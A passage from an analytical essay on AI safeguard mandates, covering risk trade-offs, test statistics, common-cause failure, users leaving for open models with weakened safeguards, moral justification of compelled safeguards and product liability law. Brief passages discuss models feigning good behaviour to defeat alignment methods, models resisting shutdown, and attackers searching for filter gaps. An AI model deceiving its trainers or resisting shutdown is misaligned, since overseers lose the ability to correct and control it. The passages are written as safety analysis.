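Graham and Wiener classify a countervailing risk by whether it is the same kind of harm as the target risk and whether it falls on the same people. When oral polio vaccine paralysed a vaccinated child, this was a "risk offset", because the kind of harm and the people at risk were the same. When it paralysed a relative, it was a "risk transfer". Chlorinating drinking water protects people from infections but may raise their risk of cancer, so it is a "risk substitution". A shutdown order that stops a runaway agent but takes a hospital's software offline is a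 "risk transformation", because both the harm and the victims are different.

Wiener draws the choice as a curve, with protection from the target risk on one axis and protection from the countervailing risk on the other. An efficient design lies on the curve, where more of one kind of protection means less of the other. He expected weaker airbags to save more children and fewer adults. Kahane later found that they did save more children, but found no significant sign that they saved fewer adults. The original bags were therefore probably not on the curve, which suggests that an apparent trade-off may just be the result of a poor design.

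Wiener argues that a regulator should look for the measure that removes the most risk after subtracting the risk it adds, rather than ban every measure with side effects or ignore those effects. The regulator should also account for the burden of the analysis itself. More study is worthwhile only while the mistakes it is likely to prevent matter more than the delay.

The main objection to this method is that analysts look for bad side effects and neglect good ones. Rascoff and Revesz (2002), in *The Biases of Risk Tradeoff Analysis*, give the example of American limits on carbon monoxide in car exhaust. Regulators tightened the limits to clean the air, but the tighter limits also reduced deaths from accidental poisoning and suicide. An analysis that left out those lives would undervalue the rule. Rascoff and Revesz trace the omission to the method's origins in the deregulation campaigns of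 the 1980s and 1990s.

Graham and Wiener had considered good side effects but expected them to be rarer than bad ones. In their view, organised groups push risks onto people with no voice in the decision, while nobody works to give bystanders an unexpected benefit. Officials may also trim such benefits if they get no credit for them. Rascoff and Revesz reply that this explains at most the harms that fall on people other than those the rule protects. They add that campaigners have a reason to seek side benefits, since the people who gain may support the rule, and that officials often couldn't remove these benefits. For example, a limit on sulphur dioxide emissions may also cut greenhouse gases.

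Neither side measured how common good and bad side effects are, but Rascoff and Revesz are right that the good ones should be counted too. If b is the benefit from good side effects, the test should be whether r × e + b is greater than s. For an AI shutdown mandate, b might include what a company learns from rehearsals about which customers depend on which model, since that would also help in an ordinary outage.

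Examining a rule's harmful side effects does not always weaken the rule. In 1999 a federal appeals court told the US Environmental Protection Agency to consider whether ground-level ozone protects people from skin cancer by blocking ultraviolet light. The agency judged the protection lost by reducing ozone negligible next to the benefits of cleaner air.

The White House's guide to regulatory analysis, Circular A-4, has included both kinds of side effect, under the terms "ancillary benefits and countervailing risks", since 2003, when Graham ran the office responsible for it. Revesz later ran the same office, and in 2023 it proposed changing the terms to "additional benefits and costs". The free-market think tank CEI objected in *Comments on Proposed Circular A-4, Regulatory Analysis* that this changed the substance as well as the wording. The government rescinded the 2023 revision in February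 2025 and restored the 2003 version, according to *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4*.

Some economists would also count the harm a mandate may do to health by making people poorer, because poorer people tend to die younger. Ralph Keeney estimated in 1990 that every $7.25 million of regulatory costs, in 1980 dollars, might lead to one death. Graham and Wiener do not count this as a countervailing risk because any other spending could have the same effect.

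### What clean tests can prove

The hardest number to find is often s, because a rare harm may not appear in testing at all. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) reminded surgeons of the rule of three. If n patients have an operation and none suffers a particular complication, the risk of that complication could still be as high as about 3/n, with 95% confidence.

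If each trial has a probability p of causing harm, the chance of n clean trials in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when n × p is about 3. After 10,000 clean trials, the 95% upper bound on p is therefore about 3 in 10,000. These trials cannot exclude a risk of 1 in 10,000, since a measure with that risk would still cause no injuries in them 37% of the time. Excluding it would take about 30,000 clean trials. The makers of the later rotavirus vaccines had to rule out a harm about as rare as RotaShield's, so they tested each vaccine in a trial with more than 60,000 infants.

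A bound on the failure rate that is good enough for an operation may be far too loose for a chatbot, which handles many more cases. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) estimates a system's expected failures by multiplying its failure rate by the number of queries. At ten million queries a day, a rate of 3 in 10,000 would mean 3,000 failures daily.

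In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) calculates how much a clean test, one with no harmful answers, should change someone's mind about a model's safety. The calculation compares two AI models on a test of 520 prompts, where one model gives harmful answers half as often as the other. If the worse model's rate is 1%, a clean result is about 14 times as likely from the safer model, which is strong evidence. If the worse model's rate is 0.1%, a clean result is only 1.3 times as likely from the safer one.

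Testing with skilled attackers is an alternative to running more prompts. If a team could break 90% of unsafe systems but only 10% of safe ones, Kaur calculates that its failure to break a system would be as strong evidence of safety as about 4,400 clean prompts at the 0.1% rate. The failure would provide no evidence if the team could break safe systems as often as unsafe ones.

The rule of three is less reassuring for AI safeguards than for surgery. Companies change the safeguards often, and a new version may fail where the old one did not, so earlier trials without a failure count for less. Many test prompts are also variations on one another, and a thousand such prompts provide less evidence than a thousand independent trials.

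Attackers are an even bigger problem. If a filter fails on one random request in a million, ordinary users will rarely find the gap, but an attacker can search for it and then use it every time. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) proposes testing a system until the chance of seeing a new kind of failure falls below a chosen limit. The basic method relies on each test input being an independent draw from the same source, but an attacker can choose inputs unlike those in the test. Without any assumption about the source, one can't guarantee any limit below 100% before testing.

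A shutdown capability is also hard to assess because trials are scarce. Even after 20 flawless drills, the chance of failure in the next one could be nearly 14%. A drill also may not resemble an emergency in which the model resists shutdown.

It would be a mistake, though, to use the upper bound as the best estimate of risk in the net-benefit test. Suppose one safeguard harmed nobody in 1,000 trials, and another harmed five people in 10,000. The first has an upper bound of 0.3% and the second an estimated risk of 0.05%, but the first may well be safer. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* warns that mixing methods in this way leads to incoherent comparisons. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* recommends using everything known about the risk and stating the uncertainty openly, because deliberately cautious bounds can backfire in later calculations.

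### When people take more risks

People may also behave differently once they have a safeguard, which a simple sum of its benefits and harms would miss. In *The Effects of Automobile Safety Regulation* (1975), the economist Sam Peltzman used data from before the American car safety rules of the 1960s to predict how many people would have died on the roads without them. The actual total was no lower. He concluded that drivers had responded to safer cars by driving less carefully, so that fewer deaths among occupants were offset by more deaths among pedestrians and more accidents overall.

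Later work mostly found a much smaller effect than Peltzman had. Leon Robertson objected in 1977 that Peltzman's figures included vehicles the rules did not cover, such as motorcycles. In 1984 John Graham and Steven Garber found that Peltzman's result depended heavily on how he had set up his equations. Alma Cohen and Liran Einav (2003) studied seat belt laws across the United States and found that belt use reduced total deaths, though by less than the government claimed. They found no significant evidence that it made drivers more careless.

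People sometimes offset part of a safety gain by taking more risks. In a study of Munich taxis in the 1980s, cabs with anti-lock brakes had about as many accidents as cabs without them, and their drivers drove more aggressively. A driver can feel better brakes on every trip but may never notice a stronger door, which could explain why the effect is larger for some devices than others.

The economist W. Kip Viscusi argued that child-resistant caps had a "lulling effect", because parents who trusted them stopped keeping medicines out of reach. But Gregory Rodgers (1996) estimated that the packaging had cut children's deaths from swallowing prescription drugs by 45%. Some parents may well have become careless, but not enough to cancel the benefit.

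An AI company knows what safeguards it has when it decides what to release, so a new safeguard may lead it to take more risk. If a filter removes 80% of the misuse risk but leads the company to release a model with three times as much risk before filtering, the remaining risk is 3 × 20%, or 60% of the original. At five times the risk, the filter produces no net gain in safety. The public may still prefer the more capable model, just as drivers may prefer to use better brakes to arrive sooner, but a regulator should not then count the full 80% as a gain in safety.

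### When safeguards fail together

Adding up average losses also hides whether failures happen separately or all at once. Ambulances can go to another hospital if one hospital's software stops, but not if the same fault stops the software at every hospital in the city.

Backup safeguards also protect less when a single cause can make several of them fail at once (common-cause failure). In *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, Dung and Mai (2025) imagine ten safety techniques that each fail 10% of the time. If the failures are independent, the chance that all ten fail together is one in ten billion. If the techniques always fail together, the chance is still 10%, and nine of them add no protection beyond the first.

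Layered safeguards are much less reliable if they share even a few causes of failure. Suppose ten techniques each fail 10% of the time, and a tenth of each one's failures come from a single cause that disables all ten. They will then fail together at least 1% of the time, which is 100 million times as often as if their failures were independent. Adding more layers with the same weakness cannot bring the figure below 1%.

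Dung and Mai compared seven methods of making AI systems behave as intended with seven conditions that might defeat them. Three methods that are easy to add to today's training process shared almost all their weaknesses. For example, a model that learned early to feign good behaviour could defeat all three. Dung and Mai call the analysis highly exploratory, and it rests on theoretical argument instead of tests. It covers training methods but not monitors or shutdown controls. The same reasoning still applies if a filter and a monitor are both built on the model they are supposed to check.

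The CrowdStrike outage of July 19, 2024 is the clearest recent example of a protective product causing a common-cause failure. CrowdStrike, an American security company, sells software that monitors computers for signs of attack. The software runs in the core of the Windows operating system, which gives it access to almost everything on the computer but also means that an error can crash the whole machine. That morning, the company sent out a faulty update that made the software try to read a 21st piece of data where only 20 existed, and the computers crashed.

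CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but many machines crashed again each time they restarted, and technicians had to repair them by hand. Microsoft estimated that 8.5 million devices were affected, less than 1% of all Windows computers. The damage was widespread because many of the affected devices belonged to airlines, banks and hospitals. Delta Air Lines cancelled about 7,000 flights, and a later study detected disruption at 759 of the 2,232 American hospitals it examined. The insurer Parametrix put the direct losses of the largest American companies, excluding Microsoft, at $5.4 billion.

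This was a defect, since a correct update would not have crashed any computers. But it was already dangerous to have so many important computers accept the same update at the same moment. CrowdStrike could have reduced that danger by sending the update to a few customers first, and it later began releasing such updates in stages.

Law explains only a small part of CrowdStrike's reach. A 2021 executive order required American federal civilian agencies to adopt this type of software, but it did not specify a supplier or apply to airlines or hospitals. New York's financial regulator has required the largest firms it supervises to have such software or an equivalent only since May 2025, after the outage. Broader security laws, insurers and the card industry's rules also encouraged companies to buy some protection, but most customers chose CrowdStrike because they thought it was good.

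A different legal commitment, Microsoft's 2009 agreement with the European Commission, may have mattered more. It required Microsoft to give rival security companies the same access as its own products. Microsoft said this kept it from closing the core of Windows to outside companies, as Apple had done on its computers. The Commission replied that Microsoft had never raised a security concern about the agreement. Microsoft could also arguably have closed the core by moving its own products out as well.

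The outage is therefore strong evidence about shared software but weak evidence about mandates. A mandate could make the problem worse if only two or three suppliers can meet its deadline or technical standard. It could also reduce the problem by requiring staged updates, which customers had not insisted on.

### Users who leave

Some people avoid a safeguard by moving to a product without one. *From Linear Risk to Emergent Harm* (Paz, 2025) argues that this is a general weakness of AI regulation, because companies and users adapt and the harm moves to places where fewer people are watching. The paper presents no data, but the effect is easy to include in the test.

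Suppose that users of a regulated system face a risk of 10 in 100,000. A mandated safeguard would halve that risk but might lead some users to switch to an unregulated alternative, where the risk is 20 in 100,000. The risk falls by 5 in 100,000 for each user who stays and rises by 10 in 100,000 for each user who leaves, so the mandate reduces total harm only if fewer than a third of users leave.

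The best evidence that users leave services that comply with a mandate comes from other internet laws. When American states began requiring age checks for pornography, searches for the largest site that complied fell 51%, while those for the largest site that did not comply rose 48%, according to David Lang and colleagues (2025). Searches are only a rough guide to visits, and some of the people who switched were probably adults who did not want to show identification.

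When Italy's privacy regulator forced ChatGPT offline there in spring 2023, David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky found that Italians turned to tools that hide a user's location. Italian programmers' output fell by about half for two working days and then recovered. But fewer people would probably bother to evade a filter, because a filter is much less restrictive than a ban.

Open models are the most obvious alternative for people who leave regulated AI services. Bahrad Sokhansanj (2025) examined more than 8,000 online listings for open models that people had deliberately altered to weaken their safeguards. In tests, the original models complied with about 19% of unsafe requests and the altered ones with 80%. The altered models are clearly available, but the number of listings does not measure how many people use them, or how many of those people would otherwise have used a regulated service.

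Some evidence suggests that users choose open models for things other companies restrict. OpenRouter, a service that gives customers access to hundreds of models, reported that open models handled about a third of its traffic in late 2025. More than half of that was roleplay, which commercial filters often interrupt. But open models are also cheaper, OpenRouter's customers are mostly developers and enthusiasts who can switch easily, and none of this traffic was a response to a legal mandate.

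Attackers have more reason than ordinary users to leave the systems a mandate covers, so those systems could keep 95% of their users and still lose most of the attackers the mandate was meant to stop.

A shutdown mandate might also drive away careful users. A bank that fears another order like the one in June 2026 could run an open model on its own computers, where the original developer cannot switch it off. The bank would be safer from a mistaken shutdown, but it would have to detect and stop a misbehaving model by itself.

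## What changes morally when the measure is compelled?

A bank that moves to an open model to escape shutdown orders has chosen which risk to take. Most of the people a mandated safeguard could hurt never make such a choice. A patient who agrees to an operation knowing that it kills one patient in 1,000 has accepted the risk, so a careful surgeon whose patient dies has usually done nothing wrong. But a surgeon who operates on a competent adult against their will commits an assault, even if the operation succeeds.

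In medicine, then, a net benefit does not replace consent. But a legislature cannot ask everyone a law will affect, and doing nothing also leaves people facing risks they never accepted. Jamrozik, Handfield and Selgelid point out in *Victims, vectors and villains* that people who cannot have a vaccine for medical reasons may bear the burden of other people's freedom to opt out. Similarly, nobody asks strangers before releasing an AI system without safeguards. Whatever a government decides, some people will face a risk they did not choose, so it needs a justification other than their consent.

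### Counting lives

Consequentialists judge a rule by its results, and they count a death caused by a safeguard the same as a death it prevents. They would think the invented safeguard that prevented 91 deaths a year and caused 13 was worth requiring, unless some alternative did better.

Consent still matters to consequentialists, but indirectly. People often know things about themselves that a regulator does not, such as an allergy, so letting them choose can spare those a safeguard would hurt. Compulsion can also make people angry and less willing to trust later official advice.

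Critics say this treats people as interchangeable. Almost everyone thinks it would be wrong for a surgeon to kill a healthy visitor and use the organs to save five patients. A mandate differs in one important way because it does not need its victims to die. The 91 people would be just as safe if the other 13 survived. But the surgeon's case shows that saving more lives is not always enough to justify taking one. The benefit to other people is no comfort to the minority whom the invented safeguard harmed on balance.

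### Protecting other people

In *On Liberty* (1859), John Stuart Mill proposed a stricter test: society may compel a competent adult only to prevent harm to others, and the adult's own good is not a sufficient reason. This test can justify compulsory measles vaccination for adults, but it can hardly justify compulsory tetanus vaccination or airbags, which mainly protect the person who has them. Mill did not apply the principle to children.

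AI filters fall on both sides of Mill's line between preventing harm to others and protecting people from themselves. A filter that refuses to help someone build a biological weapon protects other people, while one that stops an adult from reading about the risks of a drug they plan to take protects only that adult, if it protects anyone.

Flanigan (2014), in *A Defense of Compulsory Vaccination*, compares refusing a vaccine to firing a gun into the air on Independence Day. Each bullet is unlikely to hit anyone and the shooter means no harm, but the state may still forbid it, because bystanders have not agreed to the danger. Flanigan would allow compulsory vaccination under four conditions:

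- the vaccine prevents a contagious illness;
- the people exposed to the illness have not made themselves liable to the risk, for example by knowingly accepting it;
- the vaccine can limit the spread;
- the requirement respects people's right to defend themselves or others.

The last condition can excuse someone with a severe allergy to the vaccine. Flanigan compares this person to a neighbour who fires wildly to scare off a charging bear. How far the neighbour is excused depends on how much danger the gunfire creates for everyone else. Flanigan would allow the state to fine people who refuse vaccination, keep them out of some schools and jobs, and let those they infect sue them, but not to hold them down and inject them.

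A single unvaccinated person usually makes almost no difference to an epidemic, which is a difficulty for the gunfire comparison. Flanigan answers that tiny contributions add up, and that one person can still infect a baby. The philosopher Jason Brennan instead appeals to what he calls the clean hands principle. If ten marksmen are about to shoot an innocent child and invite a passer-by to fire an eleventh shot, the child will die anyway, but joining in would be wrong, and others could rightly use force to prevent it. Brennan concludes that people have a duty not to take part in harm that a group causes, and that the state may sometimes enforce this duty. He thinks even libertarians, who reject forcing people to serve the common good, should therefore accept compulsory vaccination, at least when the vaccine is effective, its side effects are rare and the disease is serious.

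Some critics doubt that libertarians can accept Brennan's argument. A post on the BMJ's medical ethics blog objects that his idea of an unacceptable risk depends on whether taking the risk increases welfare, which libertarians do not accept as a reason to restrict liberty. Bernstein (2017), in *The case against libertarian arguments for compulsory vaccination*, argues that libertarian defences of the policy either fail to justify it or justify too much. They could also justify restricting driving, for instance, since it too contributes to a danger that many people create together.

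Flanigan and Brennan both start from the danger that a person who refuses creates for others. That is a good answer to someone who simply wants to be left alone, but a much poorer one to someone who posed no danger and was hurt by the safeguard. When a vaccinated child infects a relative with the weakened polio virus, for example, the mandate itself causes the harm to others.

### Justifying a risk to each person

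T. M. Scanlon's theory of contractualism gives the injured person's complaint more weight. Under this theory, an action is wrong if it breaks rules that nobody could reasonably reject. Each person can object only on their own behalf, and small complaints do not add up to a large one. Sparing a million people a headache therefore cannot justify letting one person die. But this seems to let a person veto a safeguard that will kill them, however many lives it saves.

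Johann Frick's *Contractualism and Social Risk* (2015) tries to remove the veto by considering what each person could expect before anyone knew who would die. Rüger's *On Ex Ante Contractualism* (2018) sets out Frick's main example, in which a virus will kill a million children unless they receive one of three vaccines.

| Vaccine | What happens |
|---|---|
| 1 | Every child survives but loses the use of one leg |
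| 2 | Each child has a 99.9% chance of full health and a 0.1% chance of dying |
| 3 | 999,000 children survive unharmed, and 1,000 children whose names are known die |

Suppose a life in full health is worth 10, a life with one paralysed leg 8, and death 0. Vaccine 1 gives a child 8 for certain. Vaccine 2 gives an average of 9.99 (0.999 × 10), so a parent thinking only of their own child would choose it. About 1,000 children will die under Vaccine 2, but whoever chose it can truthfully tell every family that it offered their child the best prospects. Vaccine 3 has the same expected number of deaths, but nobody could truthfully say this to the families of its 1,000 named children.

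This reasoning helps explain what was wrong with early passenger airbags. Young children were a recognisable group, so saving adults would not have justified endangering the children.

Frick's theory gives odd results when some people are certain to die but nobody knows who they are. Rüger imagines that a test has identified the 1,000 children whom Vaccine 3 will fail, and then a computer fault wipes the names. The same children will still die, but because nobody can now tell who they are, each child again has a 99.9% chance of survival, and the vaccine is acceptable under Frick's theory.

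In another of Rüger's cases, a villain will shoot dead one of 26 hostages unless a bystander lets him injure the other 25, leaving each with a life worth 9.5. If everyone knows who would die, a contractualist should save that person. If nobody knows, each hostage's expected value is about 9.62 with the killing and 9.52 with the injuries, so under Frick's theory the bystander should allow the killing. Rüger finds it absurd that hiding the victim's identity should change the answer.

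A regulator could exploit this weakness by not looking for the people a safeguard hurts. Frick partly guards against that, because he excuses ignorance only when finding out would be unreasonably expensive. If a developer could cheaply test whether its filter fails speakers of a particular language, it cannot defend the filter by saying the risk looked equal for everyone. This reply does not help with Rüger's lost names, which no amount of money would recover.

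Other contractualists judge a risk by the harm they expect it to do, even if they cannot tell who will suffer it. Endörfer (2025), in *Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions*, discusses an Amish farmer, Jeb, who never flies but loses an arm when debris falls from a plane. Each of the ten million people under the flight paths has a one-in-a-million lifetime risk of such an injury, so about ten of them will be hurt. If any of them can object with the full weight of losing an arm, no passenger's convenience seems to outweigh that objection, and the theory would ban air travel.

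Fried (2012) argues in *Can Contractualism Save Us From Aggregation?* that this difficulty is general. Almost everything people do carries some risk to someone, so a theory that forbids weighing many people's gains against a few people's losses would rule out nearly all action.

Endörfer thinks compensation can avoid much of this problem. If Jeb is sure to receive $500,000 and that would make up for his injury, his complaint is no longer stronger than that of the people who would lose air travel. It is hard to explain on Frick's approach why the money should go to the injured, because before the accident, paying 50 cents to each person at risk is worth as much on average as paying $500,000 to each person hit, and paying $1 each is worth more. But Endörfer says it would be callous to tell Jeb afterwards that his dollar had settled the matter. Defenders of Frick's approach can reply that most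 people would prefer guaranteed compensation for injury to a small payment in advance. Endörfer answers that a large enough advance payment would change their minds, and Jeb would still be left without help.

Money cannot make up for a death, so Endörfer allows the number of deaths to break the tie. Ambulances may speed, for example, if speeding kills one person but driving slower would let two patients die. A safeguard could pass this test if it prevents more deaths than it causes, but not if it is expected to kill someone and only spares other people inconvenience.

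### Causing harm and allowing it

A government that requires a vaccine causes a few deaths but prevents more. Many people think causing a death is worse than failing to prevent one. In *Reluctance to Vaccinate* (1990), Ritov and Baron tested how far this view affects decisions. They asked people to imagine that a flu epidemic would kill 10 in every 10,000 children, and that a vaccine would prevent the flu but could itself kill some children. They then asked for the highest death rate from the vaccine at which people would still vaccinate their own child.

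Anyone who wanted only to keep the child alive should have accepted a vaccine risk of up to about 9 in 10,000. Most people gave a much lower figure, and those who were reluctant accepted about 5 in 10,000 on average. People gave similar answers when they imagined being an official deciding for many children. They were even more reluctant if the vaccine was dangerous only to a particular risk group, although the overall risk was the same and no test could show which children were in the group. They were not more reluctant if the disease was dangerous only to a risk group.

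Ritov and Baron called this omission bias, meaning that people had applied the distinction between acting and not acting where it was irrelevant. In *Omission Bias and Pertussis Vaccination*, Asch, Baron and colleagues (1994) looked for it in real decisions by sending a survey to 200 subscribers of a magazine that had published articles for and against the whooping cough vaccine. About half replied. Parents who rejected the vaccine were more likely to think it riskier than the disease, and also more likely to show omission bias. These readers were not typical parents, and a survey cannot show which attitude came first.

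Connolly and Reb argued in *Omission Bias in Vaccination Decision* (2003) that the research had shown neither a bias nor a link to omissions. One difficulty is that few people would think of accepting a vaccine deadlier than the disease, so careless answers to Ritov and Baron's question would mostly be too low and look like bias. In 2004 Baron and Ritov still found the effect in new experiments with improved methods, and suggested that people objected mainly to causing harm directly. The effect therefore seems real, but its size depends on the question. People do not always prefer inaction. In Ritov and Baron's *Outcome Knowledge, Regret, and Omission Bias* (1995), subjects judged changing a factory's production process to be better than leaving it alone, until they learned that leaving it alone would have produced a better result.

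Even a real preference for inaction is not always a mistake. In the flu experiment, the same child faced both risks, so it is hard to see why a parent should choose the larger one. But a mandate may kill one child and save two others. The child who dies might have lived without the mandate, and the parents can reasonably ask why the government put their child in danger.

Cass Sunstein and Adrian Vermeule argued in *Is Capital Punishment Morally Required?* (2005) that a government cannot avoid responsibility by distinguishing acts from omissions. Unlike a private citizen, who can stay out of a matter, a government always has some policy on it, even if that policy is to leave a danger unregulated. They argued that if each execution prevented many murders, a government that refused to execute would be responsible for the murders it failed to prevent.

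Carol Steiker, a legal scholar, replied to Sunstein and Vermeule that an execution is a purposeful killing and therefore a different kind of wrong from failing to stop someone else's crime. That is a strong objection to their own example, but it has less force against safety rules, because no regulator wants an airbag to kill a child. Sunstein and Vermeule are right that a government must answer for the deaths it could have prevented. But a government that has chosen a particular device also has a special responsibility to find out whom the device hurts and to correct it.

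### What the Supreme Court asked in 1905

In February 1902, as smallpox spread in Cambridge, Massachusetts, the city's board of health ordered everyone who had not been successfully vaccinated in the previous five years to get vaccinated, and offered the vaccine free. Henning Jacobson refused, saying that vaccination had made him very ill as a child and that he had seen it harm his son. A court fined him $5. The U.S. Supreme Court upheld the fine by seven votes to two in *Jacobson v. Massachusetts* (1905).

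Justice John Marshall Harlan's opinion let the legislature choose between competing medical theories, and the judges would not hold a new trial on whether vaccination worked. But Harlan also limited the state's power. The danger had to make the measure necessary, and in Cambridge smallpox was present and increasing. A court could strike down a health law that had "no real or substantial relation" to protecting the public, and it could step in if officials acted arbitrarily or went far beyond what public safety reasonably required.

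The Massachusetts law excused children whom a doctor certified as unfit for vaccination, but it had no such exception for adults. Harlan wrote that vaccinating an adult whose condition made it dangerous could be "cruel and inhuman in the last degree", and he assumed that the legislature had not intended this. Jacobson feared vaccination because of what had happened years before, but he lost on this point because he had not offered to prove that he was unfit at the time of the order.

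The ruling upheld only a fine, and nobody had tried to vaccinate Jacobson by force. But in 1927 the Court relied on it in *Buck v. Bell* to approve the forced sterilisation of a young woman whom Virginia had labelled "feeble-minded". Harlan's limits offer little protection when judges accept the state's account of the danger without examining it.

### When the law binds a company

Jacobson himself would have borne the risk of the vaccine. An AI mandate compels a developer, whose main complaint is that compliance costs money, and a company's claim to be left alone is much weaker than a person's claim to refuse an injection. A safeguard that stops the company from endangering others also easily satisfies Mill's principle. The mandate is harder to justify to a patient whose hospital loses a system it depends on. The patient has endangered nobody, may not know that the hospital uses AI, and cannot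 avoid the risk by paying a $5 fine, as Jacobson could.

Telling people about a safeguard can turn some of its imposed risk into accepted risk. A bank that knows who can shut down its model, under what conditions, and how often this has happened by mistake can decide whether to rely on it. Disclosure does less for users if every large provider must have the same control, because they have no alternative. It does almost nothing for the patient. Developers have good reason to withhold details that would help an attacker, but that does not justify hiding the control's existence or its record of errors. Secrecy like that imposed by Britain on Apple leaves users unable to consent at all.

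The case for exemptions is strongest when a safeguard endangers an identifiable group. Harlan's unfit adult and Flanigan's allergic patient both belong to such a group, and so might a hospital that would lose a life-support system in a shutdown. But an exemption can endanger others. If the model is out of control, keeping it running for the hospital may put strangers at risk, just as the neighbour's shots at the bear do. The hospital can reasonably claim enough warning to switch to a backup, but its claim to keep running a dangerous model is much weaker.

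Jacobson's lawyers complained that anyone the vaccine injured would get no compensation, and Harlan's opinion did not address this. Cai (2022), in *Just Social Risk Imposition and the Demand for Fair Risk Sharing*, starts from the fact that a society's own institutions create many of the risks its citizens face. As Endörfer reports, Cai argues that a society may impose such a risk only if it guarantees victims enough compensation to reasonably reduce their harm.

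This duty holds even if nobody did wrong, as when the legislature was right to require the safeguard and the developer installed it carefully. The injured person still has a claim, because the rule protected everyone else and this person could not refuse it. A small discount for every subscriber would not meet that claim, for the same reason that a dollar would not settle Jeb's. The ability to pay does not excuse carelessness, either. Endörfer notes that nobody may fire a revolver at another person's legs just because they are willing to pay for the injury.

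It is less clear who should pay. The public ordered the safeguard and benefits from it, which is a reason to share the cost through taxes. But the developer also profits from the system that made the safeguard necessary, and it usually has some choice about how to build the control. If it chose a careless design, it is at fault in the ordinary way. (Compensation schemes divide these costs in different ways.)

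A duty to compensate for everything would be unworkable, since almost every law leaves somebody slightly worse off. The claim to compensation is strongest when a severe injury falls on a few people who could not have protected themselves, and it is weak for a user who had to rephrase a harmless question. A business that lost money in a shutdown falls in between, because it may have known about the risk and could have bought insurance or kept a backup. Endörfer adds that the people who must pay can object too. If a safeguard would injure so many people that compensating them would be unaffordable, that would be a reason not to require it.

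## Who pays when a required safeguard causes harm?

A person injured by a required safeguard may have a strong moral claim to compensation, but they bear the loss unless the law makes someone else pay. Courts and legislatures can shift the loss to the firm that built the safeguard, the government that required it, or a common fund. In the United States, they have tried all three for vaccines but have barely begun to decide among them for AI safeguards.

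### The firm that obeyed the law

The compliance defence is the argument that a firm is not liable because it did what the law required. In most American states, it helps a defendant but does not settle the case. Under the usual rule, as given in the American Law Institute's 1998 summary of product liability law, a jury may take into account that a product met a safety regulation but can still find the product defective. A product that breaks a safety regulation, however, is defective with respect to the risks the regulation was meant to reduce.

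Courts generally don't treat compliance with a safety regulation as a complete defense, mainly because most safety regulations set a minimum. Agencies write them slowly, often with information from the manufacturers, and a regulation can stay in force long after someone has found a better design. For example, a carmaker could pass the early airbag test with a bag that would kill a child. If passing had been a complete defense, carmakers would have had less reason to do better than the test required.

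There are reasons to give compliance more weight. A jury sees the person a design injured but not the people it saved, and two juries can fault a company for opposite choices. Texas therefore presumes that a manufacturer is not liable if its product met a mandatory federal standard covering the risk, but the victim can rebut this by showing that the standard was inadequate.

The defence that a firm complied with the law is strongest when the law required the feature that caused the harm, because the firm had no lawful alternative. If the law set only a minimum standard, the firm could have done more.

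### When a federal rule blocks a state claim

Most American injury claims arise under state law, but federal law overrides, or pre-empts, state law where the two conflict. Two Supreme Court cases about the same car safety standard show that pre-emption can depend heavily on why the federal agency wrote its rule as it did.

In 1992 Alexis Geier was badly hurt when she crashed a 1987 Honda Accord into a tree in Washington. She was wearing her seat belt, but the car had no airbag, and she argued that this was a design defect. The federal standard when the car was made required only a minority of new cars to have automatic protection, and it let manufacturers choose the kind. In *Geier v. American Honda* (2000), the Supreme Court ruled against her by five votes to four because a state duty to install airbags would have defeated the Transportation Department's plan. The department had wanted a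 gradual introduction and a mix of devices, partly because it feared a public backlash if every car had an airbag.

*Williamson v. Mazda* (2011) concerned Thanh Williamson, who died in a 2002 collision while wearing a lap belt in an aisle seat of a Mazda minivan. The standard let manufacturers fit either a lap belt or a lap-and-shoulder belt in that seat, and her family argued that Mazda should have fitted the lap-and-shoulder belt. This time all eight participating justices let the claim go ahead. The department had allowed the choice mostly because shoulder belts in those seats did not seem worth the cost. It was not trying to preserve a mix of belt types, so a state could hold Mazda to a higher standard without interfering with a federal objective.

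A state claim also fails if the company could not have obeyed both state and federal law. In *PLIVA v. Mensing* (2011), patients argued that generic drug makers should have put stronger warnings on their labels. Federal law required those labels to match the brand-name drug's, so the Supreme Court blocked the claims.

The same reasoning would apply to a federal shutdown rule for AI. If an order required a developer to stop a model completely, a state court could hardly hold the developer liable for stopping it. If the rule only required some means of stopping, and the developer chose a crude one, *Williamson* suggests that a claim against the developer would survive. But if the regulator had let developers choose because it wanted their controls to differ, so that one flaw could not disable them all, the developer could argue that *Geier* protected its choice.

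### The European Union's new directive

In the European Union, the compliance defence fully protects a manufacturer from liability, but only in a narrow set of cases. *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) covers products that companies place on the market after December 8, 2026. It makes manufacturers liable for injuries from defective products even if they were not careless, and it counts software as a product. Its recitals confirm that software includes AI systems that run in the cloud and that AI providers count as manufacturers.

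A manufacturer escapes liability if it proves that the defect "is due to compliance of the product with legal requirements". The requirements must have caused the defect, so complying with them is not enough. Suppose a law required a single command that stops every data centre at once, and an attacker used that command to cut off a medical device. The developer could argue that the law required the weakness. If the law had required only the ability to stop the data centres, and the developer had chosen a single command for convenience, the defence should fail. A design standard, which prescribes the method, therefore leaves more victims without compensation than a performance standard, which prescribes only the result.

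Several other rules help people harmed by a bad safeguard. When judging a product "whose very purpose is to prevent damage", a court must consider any failure to prevent that damage, so a monitor may be defective because it missed a real danger. The court presumes that a product was defective if it broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent the kind of injury the victim suffered. It can also presume a defect when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the victim has shown that a defect is likely. The manufacturer may rebut either presumption. Its liability is not reduced if a third party, such as a hacker, also contributed to the harm, and it cannot use a contract to limit what it owes the injured person.

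The directive leaves out much of the harm that AI safeguards are likely to do. It covers death, physical or medically recognised psychological injury, damage to private property and the loss of personal data. A business that loses a week's sales in a mistaken shutdown cannot claim compensation under it. A user whose monitored chats leak can claim only if the leak causes one of the covered kinds of damage, though data protection law may provide a separate remedy.

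If nobody is liable, perhaps because the compliance defence succeeded, a member state may compensate the victim through a special scheme, "preferably not funded by public revenue". That preference makes sense when a manufacturer has gone bankrupt, but it is harder to defend when lawmakers required the feature that caused the injury.

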